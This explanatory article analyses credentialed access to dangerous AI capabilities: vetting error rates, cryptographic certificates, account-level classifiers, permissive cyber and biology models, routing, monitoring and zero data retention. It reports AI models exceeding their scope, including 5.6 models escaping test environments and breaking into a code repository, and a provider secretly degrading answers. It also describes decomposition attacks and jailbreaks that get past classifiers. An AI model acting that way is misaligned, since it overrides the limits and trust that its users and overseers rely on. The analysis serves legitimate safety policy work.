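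Experts would define the categories by dividing a dangerous activity into parts and estimating how often each part serves harmless and harmful ends. For work with a dangerous pathogen, the parts might be obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and operating the special equipment. This division guards against what security researchers call a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a forbidden question into several that look innocent. A filter that checks only the wording of each question may let them all through, but under Wybitul's system the attacker would need a credential for each sensitive part. The paper acknowledges that the method works less well where every part of a dangerous activity is also essential to ordinary research.

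Wybitul estimates that commercial identity services charge a one-time fee of less than $2 per user, so a provider could check 100,000 people for under $200,000. For that price, the provider mainly gets a record of who asked what, which helps investigators after an incident and deters people who fear being traced. The estimate excludes the cost of the staff who would have to assess certificates and projects.

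Wybitul also argues that the system would inconvenience few people. Even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries, according to an estimate based on usage data for Anthropic's models. For comparison, Anthropic's blocking classifiers wrongly refuse about 0.5% of queries. But the burden would be uneven, since most users would never notice the rule and a virologist might encounter it in almost every conversation.

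A provider could avoid this burden by asking for verification only where it would otherwise refuse everyone. Legitimate users would lose nothing, since those who declined verification would get the same refusal as before. But this would be less safe than refusing everyone, because some attackers will pass the check. Wybitul replies that providers can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. Nobody has yet tested the system, and researchers in some countries can't obtain strict certificates. Wybitul suggests manual approval for them.

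### Cryptographic credentials

A computer can check whether a cryptographic credential is genuine, whereas a scanned certificate needs a reviewer to judge it. SecureDNA, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, has exemption certificates for researchers permitted to order hazardous sequences. If a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus had no certificate, the system would block its order for such sequences just as it would block a terrorist's.

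Such certificates rely on pairs of digital keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that a signature is genuine, but can't use it to create one. In simplified form, a certificate for DNA orders could work like this:

1. A researcher creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key on a device in her laboratory.
2. A body that the DNA manufacturer trusts, such as her university's biosafety office, checks her identity and her project.
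3. The office writes a short statement, which names her public key, the sequences she may order and an expiry date. It signs the statement with its own private key. The signed statement is the certificate.
4. The researcher attaches the certificate to her order and signs the order with her private key.
5. The manufacturer's computer confirms both signatures. It then checks that the certificate covers the sequence, has not expired and is not on a list of cancelled certificates.

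The certificate protects against several kinds of fraud. A forger can't produce the office's signature without the office's private key. If a researcher with permission for one virus adds another to the certificate, the signature no longer matches. A thief who copies the certificate file can't sign an order, because the file doesn't contain the researcher's private key. The certificate does not help if the office approves the wrong person, if a thief gets control of the device, or if the researcher gives the DNA to someone else.

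AI providers could use certificates like this to avoid repeating each other's work. A biosafety office that knows a researcher could vouch for her once, and several providers could accept its signature. However, the permission would be harder to apply to AI questions than to DNA orders. A computer can compare the exact sequence in a DNA order with a list, but people can express the same dangerous idea to an AI model in many ways, so the provider would still need something like Wybitul's categories to decide which certificate a question requires.

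OpenAI already uses this kind of cryptography for a narrower purpose. It requires individual Daybreak users to register at least one physical security key, which holds a private key that nobody can copy to another device. Users can also keep other ways to sign in, such as a passkey (a similar digital key) stored on a phone. When a user registers the physical key, it sends signed information about its model so OpenAI can confirm that it is an approved type. Signing in with the physical key shows that the person has the device, but not what they have permission to do.

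### How many mistakes a check makes

No check sorts applicants perfectly, and probably few applicants are attackers. This combination has surprising results, as an invented example can show.

Suppose that 100,000 people apply, 50 of them malicious, and that the check admits 95% of legitimate applicants and rejects 90% of malicious ones. It stops 45 malicious applicants and admits five, but it also refuses about 5,000 legitimate applicants. Less than 1% of the people it refuses are malicious.

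A gatekeeper who assumed that a refused applicant had bad intent would be wrong more than 99 times out of 100. The check is still useful because it reduces the malicious share from one in 2,000 applicants to about one in 19,000 approved users.

The next table compares this check with a looser and a stricter one. The percentages are again invented.

| Rule | Legitimate applicants admitted | Malicious applicants rejected | Legitimate applicants refused | Malicious applicants admitted | Malicious share of those refused |
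|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 99% | 70% | 1,000 | 15 | 3.4% |
| Original | 95% | 90% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Stricter | 80% | 98% | 20,000 | 1 | 0.2% |

As the rule gets stricter, it refuses more legitimate applicants for each additional attacker it stops. Moving from the looser rule to the original one stops ten more attackers and refuses 4,000 more legitimate applicants, or 400 per attacker. Moving from the original rule to the stricter one stops only four more attackers and refuses another 15,000 legitimate applicants, or about 3,750 per attacker.

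A gatekeeper has to compare the two kinds of harm to choose between the rules. If each refusal of a legitimate applicant costs society $10,000 in lost protection, the first step costs about $4 million per attacker stopped and the second about $37 million. The second step could make sense for a tier that lets a user attack a power grid, but it would be hard to justify for one that only allows malware analysis.

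The results also depend on the share of applicants who are malicious. Suppose all 50 attackers apply for the most permissive tier, which has only 2,000 applicants. The original check would then refuse about 98 legitimate applicants and 45 malicious ones, so nearly a third of those refused would be attackers. A gatekeeper for such a tier has good reason to examine every refused application closely, and this is practical because there are only about 140 of them.

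Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days. If everyone the original check refuses tries once more, and the results are independent, the number of legitimate applicants shut out falls from 5,000 to about 250, while the number of attackers admitted rises from five to nine or ten. An attacker who kept trying would have a better than even chance of getting in by the seventh attempt.

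In practice the results of repeated attempts are related, because a forged document that failed once will probably fail again. A gatekeeper can strengthen this effect by keeping a record of earlier applications and asking for better evidence each time. Honest applicants can usually supply that evidence if they know what was missing, which is a good reason to tell them.

### When an approved user is the danger

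The example leaves out approved users who turn dishonest later, lose their account to a thief or run a few requests for a friend.

Entry rules can make it less likely that accounts are lent or stolen. OpenAI forbids approved users from reselling access or passing on other people's requests. Customers in its lower biology tier must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. Physical security keys make an account harder to steal, but the owner can still hand the key to someone else.

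Even a low rate of such failures can create more dangerous accounts than mistakes at entry do. Suppose that in a year one in 10,000 approved users turns dishonest, lends out their access or has their account stolen. Under the original rule there are about 95,000 approved users, so nine or ten accounts become dangerous, roughly twice as many as the five that got past the check. Under the stricter rule there are about 80,000, and eight accounts become dangerous.

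Counting both kinds of dangerous account, the stricter rule reduces the total from about 14 to nine but refuses 15,000 more legitimate applicants. A gatekeeper would probably do better to keep the original rule and spend the money on monitoring approved accounts, because monitoring can catch both attackers who passed the check and users who became dangerous later.

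## Building the limits into the model and testing them

Once a gatekeeper has approved someone, its system has to treat that person differently. One way is to train a separate model for each level of permission and leave the dangerous knowledge out of all but a few. This is very hard to bypass, because no prompt can extract knowledge the model never learned. But as Wybitul points out, a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of versions.

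AI companies use cheaper methods, such as switching blocking classifiers on and off by account, training a second model that refuses less, or sending risky requests to a weaker model. Confining dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model is so far only a research proposal.

### Switching classifiers by account

A provider can adjust a blocking classifier for one customer without changing the model. Anthropic's cyber programme and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue both work this way.

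According to Anthropic's guide to the programme, an administrator on a business plan can give the permission to particular roles or to a workspace (a section of the account with its own members). A bank can therefore give its attack testers Red Team Access while keeping the ordinary safeguards for its programmers. On Anthropic's Team plans, the permission applies to everyone in the organisation.

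The permission covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic's biology safeguards stay on in every tier, and nobody may use the models for extortion, mass destruction of data or denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working. Help Net Security reports that real-time blocks on deploying ransomware apply even under Red Team Access.

Providers can change classifiers quickly because doing so doesn't require retraining the model. But a classifier must not delay the answer much, so it is sometimes less capable than the model it guards, and Wybitul warns that attackers can exploit this gap.

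### Training a model that refuses less

Switching off the classifier leaves the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI published an example in which the request was for a tool that bypasses the prompts of Keychain, the password store on Apple computers, and decrypts cookies from the Chrome browser. GPT‑5.6 Sol refused both with and without the blocks outside the model. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, an earlier model for approved users, also refused. Only GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further to reduce such refusals, answered.

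The extra training also changed what the model was good at. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. But it did worse at finding flaws and writing reports on them, which OpenAI says is because its reports were shorter and less detailed. A security team may therefore want the permissive model for some tasks and the ordinary one for others.

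Its successor, GPT‑6 Cyber, outperforms GPT‑6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's report of OpenAI's announcement. If so, approved users get a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. This helps defenders but also makes a stolen account more valuable.

OpenAI took a similar approach in biology with GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5. The company gave GPT‑5.5 more training on the life sciences and taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. In the new model's system card (the safety document published with a release), OpenAI describes trusted access and responsible deployment as the "primary safeguard". The design relies heavily on vetting, because a malicious user who gets through will meet few refusals.

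GPT‑Rosalind‑6 has the same parameters as GPT‑6 Astra, so its lower refusal rate must come from a different setting or instruction. OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that it trained the model to have an adjustable refusal boundary, so that it can be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. GPT‑Rosalind‑6 may use the same ability to refuse less often.

An adjustable boundary saves the provider from maintaining a second model, but the public model then already contains the permissive behaviour. The provider has to make sure that users can't move the boundary themselves, whereas it could keep a separate permissive model away from the public entirely.

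### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. When the model's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, the system notifies the user and passes the question to a less powerful model (Fortune, 2026). Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* identifies that model as Claude Opus 4.8.

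False alarms do less damage when the filter sends flagged questions to a weaker model instead of blocking them. A student whose harmless question about a virus triggers the filter can still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. If that answer is worth 80% as much to the student as the stronger model's would have been, the student loses 20% of the value instead of all of it. The provider could then make five times as many false alarms as with outright blocks and do the same total harm to legitimate users, so it can use a more sensitive filter.

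Routing protects the public only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task. A wider gap between the two models makes the fallback safer but less useful to honest users.

Routing alone sorts requests, not users. It becomes credentialed access when approved users can still reach the stronger capability, as they can through the Mythos models in Anthropic's cyber programme.

A provider can also put a powerful model inside a product that limits what customers can ask of it. In August, Anthropic let business customers run Claude Mythos 5 in Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests patches. Anthropic also accepts applications from security firms that want to build "constrained products", whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Such a product is much harder to misuse than an open conversation. But it does only the jobs its designers planned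 for, so it may be of little use to a team facing an unfamiliar attack.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A model's knowledge of virology is normally spread across its parameters, so a provider can't simply switch it off. Wybitul proposes to gather it in one place during training:

1. The provider trains the model to lose its knowledge of each sensitive field, a process called unlearning.
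2. It trains a new model to imitate the stripped one. The new model has a small extra module for each field.
3. During this training, examples from virology change only the virology module. The technique for directing the changes in this way is called gradient routing.
4. The new model learns to activate a module only when it needs that field.

Suppose an unverified user then asks a sensitive question about viruses. As the model begins to answer, it activates the virology module. An outside program detects this, looks up the user's permissions and stops the answer.

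An attacker can try to get information past an ordinary filter by disguising the subject of a question. Here, a disguise that kept the module inactive would also prevent the attacker from getting the knowledge stored in it. The modules would be small, so they would probably add little delay.

Wybitul describes the method as "entirely theoretical". The unlearning step is the most doubtful, because many existing techniques hide knowledge without removing it. If some of the virology remained in the main model, an attacker might reach it without activating the module. The model might also infer some of the missing virology from the general biology it retains. Researchers would have to test both possibilities before a provider could rely on the method.

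### Which layer stops the request

The companies have tested the deployed methods on their own models. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, measured whether a model would help someone evade the safety screening of DNA orders (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

| Model and setting | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, no special access | Simulated cyber operations completed | 0 of 50 | Help Net Security |
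| Claude Opus 5.5, Defense Access | Same | 4 of 50 | Help Net Security |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Red Team Access | Same | 34 of 50 | Help Net Security |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, public | Advanced cyber requests completed | 1.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Same | 2.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | Same | 57.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | Same | 95.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT‑6 Astra | Biological risk questions refused | 29.2% | Infobae |
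| GPT‑Rosalind‑6 | Same | 9.4% | Infobae |
| GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 | Same | 1.8% | Infobae |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra, early version, biology classifiers off | Screening-evasion requests refused | 2.1% | SecureBio |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra, updated version, biology classifiers off | Same | 100% | SecureBio |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra, full safeguards | Same | 100% | SecureBio |

In OpenAI's cyber test, removing the outside blocks changed little because the trained refusals remained. This does not mean that OpenAI's classifiers are weak. A request succeeds only if the model is willing to answer and the classifier lets it through:

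share completed = share the model would answer × share of those that the classifier lets through

For Sol, the figures are 2.0% × 75% = 1.5%. The 75% covers only the few requests that Sol did not refuse, so it doesn't show how many the classifier would stop if it were paired with a model that refused less often.

SecureBio found the reverse in biology. With the biology classifiers off, the early version of GPT‑6.2 Astra refused almost no requests on the screening test, whereas earlier models had refused every one. With the full safeguards on, it refused every request, but only because safeguards outside the model blocked them, so a test of the finished product would have missed the fault.

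SecureBio reported the fault on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version by 6 November, before the public release on 17 November. The fault mattered particularly for credentialed access, because approved users would have met almost no refusals on this task if OpenAI had switched off those classifiers for them. A gatekeeper should therefore test each layer separately and in the combination that each tier will use.

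It should also repeat the tests with every new version. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol after both became less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. TheZvi quotes OpenAI's admission in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and credits the company for reporting it plainly.

### Reading the scores

In cybersecurity, OpenAI measured the share of individual requests that a model completes. Anthropic's benchmark, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to complete whole operations, so the result depends on skill as well as permission. Under Red Team Access, none of the 50 attempts was blocked, but 16 failed. These failures must have come from the model's limited skill or its own refusals.

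Fifty attempts is also a small sample, and it covered only ten challenges. The four successes under Defense Access may all have come from one challenge that the classifiers handled badly. The results differ clearly between no access and Red Team Access, but they give only a rough estimate of how often someone with Defense Access could complete an attack.

The other 46 attempts under Defense Access were blocked "at some point". Some may have got through several stages first. An attacker could keep the output from those stages and finish the work by hand or with another model, so it would help to know how far each attempt got.

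The biology test has a similar problem, because refusals can hide a model's knowledge. OpenAI scored each model on its most frequent answer out of 32 to each question. GPT‑Rosalind‑6 got 78.3% of the questions right and GPT‑6 Astra 63.3%. The two models have the same parameters, so the 15-point gap almost certainly reflects the limits on their answers, not a difference in knowledge.

OpenAI corrects for this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT‑Rosalind‑6 scores 85.0% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as a sign of High capability, Infobae reported. Counting refusals as correct probably overstates the model's knowledge, but it prevents a model from looking harmless just because it refuses to answer.

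Outside testers can't make such corrections as easily if they receive only a model that refuses. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio wrote that a high refusal rate "limited further analysis". For GPT‑6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio a version without biological safeguards. Outsiders need this kind of access to find out both what a model can do and which safeguard stops it from doing so.

### Blocked work and determined attackers

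The cyber tests count how often advanced attack requests succeed but not how often the safeguards block legitimate work. A useless model that refused every request would therefore look perfectly safe for the public.

Both companies acknowledge the problem, and Anthropic warns approved users that they may still run into refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, an early OpenAI customer, says fewer refusals help researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI chose to publish his comment, so it is weak evidence of what most users experience.

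Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can interrupt long tasks. Suppose a security investigation takes 100 requests and the errors are independent. At the 0.5% rate that Wybitul cites, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. In practice errors cluster, so some investigations would run smoothly and others would stop repeatedly. Security work resembles attacks more closely than ordinary conversation does, so its error rate is probably higher than average.

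A better test would include a second set of requests, taken from the daily work of the people the tier is meant to serve. The developer could then report how many dangerous requests succeed and how many legitimate ones fail. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark similarly checks whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and answers harmless ones.

Determined evasion is harder to measure because a completion rate describes how a model responds to a fixed list of requests, while a real attacker can try something else after each refusal. SecureBio warns that jailbreaks can get past classifiers and recommends keeping refusals in the model as another layer of protection. OpenAI says its own tests and those of outside experts found Astra significantly more robust than GPT‑5.6 Sol, but that doesn't mean nobody can break it.

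The figures that distinguish the cyber tiers also have little outside evidence behind them. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* notes that its journalists could not independently verify OpenAI's completion rates. A difference as large as 2% versus 95% is unlikely to be due to chance, but OpenAI wrote the questions and decided what counted as completing them.

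Some safeguards check what a model does as well as what it says. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use auto-review, which examines actions that need extra permissions before the model takes them and can stop destructive ones. This could catch a harmful action that began with an innocent request. But customers can leave it off, and an attacker with an approved account would have good reason to do so.

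### Telling users that they are limited

A provider also has to decide whether to tell users when it has limited an answer. Anthropic notified Claude Fable 5 users when it rerouted their questions about cybersecurity or biology, but it planned to hide the limit on one other subject.

The subject was the development of advanced language models, including the infrastructure for training them and the design of AI chips. If Fable 5 detected such a request, it would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without warning the user. The company listed three ways to do this: changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal signals as it worked, and applying a small amount of extra training.

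Anthropic disclosed the policy on page 13 of the system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. But users could not tell whether it applied to a particular answer. The programmer Simon Willison believed Anthropic had not announced silent interventions of this kind before.

Anthropic defended the limit by saying that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical limit would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

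Those numbers are less reassuring for the affected organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would affect roughly 30% or more of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). They may well use Claude much more than average, which would lower the share, but a few users could still run into the limit regularly.

Critics objected within a day. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that the policy would affect a small percentage of users, but worried that these included people who help AI spread and help others understand it. Other critics feared that the limits, and especially the secrecy, would hinder academic research.

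Secrecy does have one advantage for a gatekeeper, which is that an attacker who receives a poor answer may not realise there is a restriction to bypass. An attacker who sees a refusal knows the attempt has failed and can change the request and try again.

But honest users can't tell when their answers have been limited either. A researcher who gets a refusal can look for help elsewhere, but one who gets deliberately weak code may spend days correcting it or conclude that a sound idea doesn't work. Users whom the limit never affects also have reason to doubt their answers, because they can't tell that they are unaffected. A well-funded rival can notice the difference more easily by comparing the answers with those of other models. The secrecy therefore probably harms small research groups the most, even though Anthropic had the least reason to fear them.

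Anthropic reversed the decision within two days of the release. It told WIRED that it would make the limits visible, admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether.

Under the new policy, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology. Leodex reports that the visible limits will produce more false alarms, and that Anthropic gave no date for reducing them. More people will therefore get a weaker model for harmless work, but they will know about it and can complain or use another product.

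Visible limits can also annoy people. In a reaction that appears with *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a programmer who had used Fable 5 to find bugs in a project of 200,000 lines called it "very jarring" and kind of offensive to have a question rejected. A notice that explains how to get permission may soften that reaction. In a credentialed scheme, security testers who see that their legitimate work has been blocked also know to apply for access, whereas those who receive a secretly weakened answer may report that the system under test is safe.

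## Monitoring approved users and withdrawing access

Entry checks can't catch every dangerous account, so a gatekeeper has to monitor the accounts it approves and be able to close them quickly. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak show what this involves over the life of an account.

### Signing in and switching the permission on

OpenAI requires individuals who join Daybreak Blue to have at least one other secure sign-in method besides the physical security key. It turns off passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary recovery by email, all of which thieves can intercept or guess. But a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may never get the account back.

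Organisations in Daybreak Red must make their staff use single sign-on, so when an employee leaves, the employer can cut off access to the model and everything else by closing one company login. By default, OpenAI also accepts GPT‑6 Cyber requests from a customer's software only if they come from approved network addresses.

That software identifies itself with an access key, a secret code that it sends with each request. Each key belongs to one project, and an administrator has to enable Daybreak for that project, so a key taken from a company's public chatbot can't open the cyber models the company uses. OpenAI's onboarding guide does not set an expiry date for these keys. Short-lived keys would add protection, because a copied key would stop working soon after it was issued.

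Approval alone does not relax any safeguards. An administrator first has to turn Daybreak on for particular staff or projects, and people who use it through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, then have to switch it on before making a request. These steps reduce the time in which a mistake or a stolen login could do serious damage. Administrators can turn the permission off, and OpenAI tells them to allow 10 to 15 minutes for a change to take effect.

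### Why one request is not enough

Even with these controls, an attacker may be using a properly secured account. The provider then has to recognise misuse from the requests themselves, and a single request often reveals little. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question is normal for a defender, but together they may point to an attack.

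Combining evidence from several requests can greatly change the estimated chance that a user is an attacker. Suppose that one approved user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that attackers ask a certain kind of question twice as often as defenders do. One such question raises the chance that the user is an attacker to about one in 5,000. Ten of them, if each is independent evidence, multiply the original odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 9%. A system that judges each request alone and then deletes it would estimate the chance at about one in 5,000 every time.

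At 9%, about ten out of eleven users with the same record are honest, so the pattern justifies a closer look at the account but not an automatic ban.

OpenAI added more monitoring for GPT‑6 Cyber. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that this includes checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has authorised. The Vanguard USA reported that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

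### Clients' secrets and zero data retention

The requests a provider most wants to examine are often the ones users most need to keep secret. A security firm may give the model a client's source code or details of an unrepaired flaw. Anyone who stole the provider's records would get a list of ways into the client's systems.

Under a contract term called zero data retention, the provider keeps no record of a customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them, so it can't look back over earlier requests to find a pattern. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately.

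Anthropic responded to this problem by restricting zero retention. Business customers using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must let the company keep their data for 30 days. Axios reported that Anthropic called this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

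About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention. It was testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which works as follows:

1. The customer's requests and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that its staff don't have.
2. Automated systems compare related requests and look for signs of misuse.
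3. If they find any, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity.
4. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to act against the account.
5. A customer who disagrees can investigate the alert and choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

By late November, OpenAI generally required this system for Daybreak projects that use zero retention. Honest customers are much better off with it than if they had to choose between secrecy and access. But it depends heavily on the automated systems, because OpenAI's staff can't read the requests to check whether an alert is right. A customer who is the attacker may learn from the full alert which behaviour to disguise next time. OpenAI also has to make sure that such a customer can't delete or alter the stored record.

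Anthropic's rule lets the company keep the evidence, so a malicious customer can't tamper with it. But customers have to trust Anthropic with their secrets for 30 days, and an attacker who works slowly may leave only part of the evidence within any 30-day period.

Neither arrangement helps most individuals keep their work secret. Zero retention does not come with Daybreak approval, and OpenAI doesn't offer it on personal ChatGPT plans. A freelance researcher may have promised a client as much confidentiality as a large firm would, but has fewer ways to keep that promise.

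### The dispute over training

This gap became a public dispute in late October, when OpenAI emailed people who use Daybreak Blue through personal accounts. From 29 November, it planned to train its models on their Daybreak sessions, even if they had turned off the setting that allows training. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says this would help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The change did not apply to business customers.

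The plan to train on Daybreak Blue sessions reversed an earlier protection. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to turn on its strictest account security, which automatically switches training off. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, researchers objected because their sessions often contain unpublished flaws from clients' projects, and someone who has promised to keep these secret can't hand them over for training.

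OpenAI then sent a second email promising these users a separate way to opt out, with details to follow shortly before the change. OpenAI could still use sessions flagged by a safety check for safety purposes. Cornelißen welcomed the concession but pointed out that users would have to find and turn on an opt-out to get the protection their data previously had by default.

Several questions were still unanswered at the end of October. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not explained whether it would filter out unrepaired flaws, how long it would keep the sessions or whether people would read them. One user asked on OpenAI's forum how to tell when a Codex session counts as a Daybreak session.

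Distrust that began in mathematics made the reaction worse. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had uploaded to Codex their drafts about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Soon afterwards, OpenAI presented its own proof. The company denied training on the drafts, but the suspicion alerted researchers to what they might risk by uploading their own work.

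Monitoring users' sessions and training models on them create different risks. A safety team needs to see a suspicious session only for as long as it takes to investigate. Training can leave traces of the session in a model that other people use, and the provider can't easily remove them later. A user could therefore reasonably let the provider keep safety records for 30 days but refuse to let it train on their sessions.

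The plan could also weaken monitoring. Infobae reported that some specialists said they would leave the programme. If careful researchers leave or take their most sensitive work elsewhere, OpenAI will learn less about what legitimate security work looks like, which will make misuse harder to recognise.

OpenAI also planned that, from 20 November, it would no longer relax safeguards for individuals who connect their own software to Daybreak Blue. They could still use it through Codex or move to a business account, and a business account would also exempt them from the training plan. Freelancers who can afford a business account would probably be safer using one for clients' work.

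### How access leaves the approved circle

Account monitoring does little if people reach the model by another route. In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays the report that the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access about two weeks after the announcement.

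One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group also used information that hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models, so the group did not need to deceive the people who vetted Glasswing's partners. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". A gatekeeper therefore has to apply its sign-in and network rules as strictly to its suppliers as to its customers.

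The evidence that the group had access is fairly strong, because Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The claim that nobody used the model for cybersecurity is weaker, because the source's word is the only evidence for it. Anthropic could check that claim against its records, which is one argument for keeping them.

Approved users can also share their access with others, although OpenAI bans reselling it. The ban extends to building Daybreak into services for customers, and a business may use it only for internal security work by its own authorised team. If a small firm lets a friend's company use its account, OpenAI will see an approved user doing more work than usual. Network rules may reveal this if the friend connects from elsewhere, but not if the firm's own staff type in the friend's requests.

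OpenAI permits some of the same conduct for selected companies. Its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program lets approved partners use its cyber models in security products, managed services and work for customers. This can protect organisations that would never apply for access themselves. But OpenAI may know a partner well and still know little about that partner's customers, so much of the protection against misuse depends on whom the partner accepts and how closely it monitors them.

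### When the model exceeds its permission

An honest user on a secure account can still cause an incident if the model goes further than the user asked. For example, a company might ask a model to test one server, and the model might break into a neighbouring server that belongs to someone else. OpenAI had this problem over the summer, when its 5.6 models escaped from internal test environments and broke into part of a major online code repository.

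OpenAI trained GPT‑6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also trained it to be more cautious about what users intend. IBTimes Australia reported that in OpenAI's tests, the older GPT‑5.6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT‑6 Cyber in 0.07%. The next table shows what these rates would mean in use, assuming that each run carries the same independent risk.

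| Model | Rate | Expected violations in 100,000 runs | Chance of at least one in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Cyber | 5.51% | 5,510 | 99.7% |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | 0.07% | 70 | 6.8% |

The new model's violation rate is about 79 times lower. In 100 runs, a team would almost certainly see a violation from the old model but probably not from the new one. Over 1,000 runs, the new model would still have about an even chance of at least one violation. If customers ran it 79 times as often as the old model, the total number of violations would be about the same as before.

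Violation rates in deployment could be higher or lower than in these tests. OpenAI tested both models without the safety instructions they receive in deployment, which should reduce violations. But GPT‑6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the summer's break-in, so the model may do better on tests that resemble that incident than in a client's unfamiliar network. The rates also don't measure severity, so reading one file outside the permitted folder and shutting down a hospital's server could each count as one violation.

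Such violations complicate monitoring because the account's activity may look just like an attack by its owner. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within the approved scope, and its Cyber Abuse Policy covers activity "in excess of granted authorization", so an honest customer could break the rules because the model made a mistake. To judge such a case fairly, OpenAI would need to know what the user asked for and what the model did, but under zero retention only the customer may have that record.

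### Suspension, appeal and penalties

OpenAI can respond to suspicious activity without closing an account. It can block or slow a single request, send it to another model, or limit access temporarily. These milder measures make sense when the evidence is uncertain, because wrongly blocking one request harms a security team much less than losing the model in the middle of an incident.

An approved user who runs into an unexpected block can contact support. OpenAI asks for the exact message, the request ID and a short description of the task with confidential details removed. It tells users not to send the targets of an attack test or clients' confidential data unless it specifically asks for them. This protects clients, but it may leave out the details that would prove the work was authorised.

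Customers with zero retention have a similar problem. They can appeal a decision by showing OpenAI the content behind an alert, but their contract with a client may forbid it. In August, OpenAI did not let applicants who failed Daybreak's verification retry or appeal.

The company's contracts support these decisions. Daybreak's controls include legal attestations, according to SecurityBrief UK, so a user who breaks the rules may also have broken a formal promise. The company can then close the account and may be able to sue, but the owners of a front company can abandon that business and apply under another name.

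A licensed scheme could have stronger penalties than the company schemes. If a law governed admission, it could make it an offence to lie on an application or lend out access, and courts could fine or imprison offenders. Companies can't impose such penalties themselves, but ordinary criminal law still applies to their users. In most countries, breaking into someone else's computer is a crime whether or not the person has an approved account.

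OpenAI's guides to Daybreak explain how to apply and report problems, but give no figures on refused applications, suspended accounts or appeals. The company says thousands of security professionals take part. If it wrongly suspended 1% of them, dozens of people could lose tools they use for legitimate work, and nobody could learn this from the guides.

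## Who should decide on access

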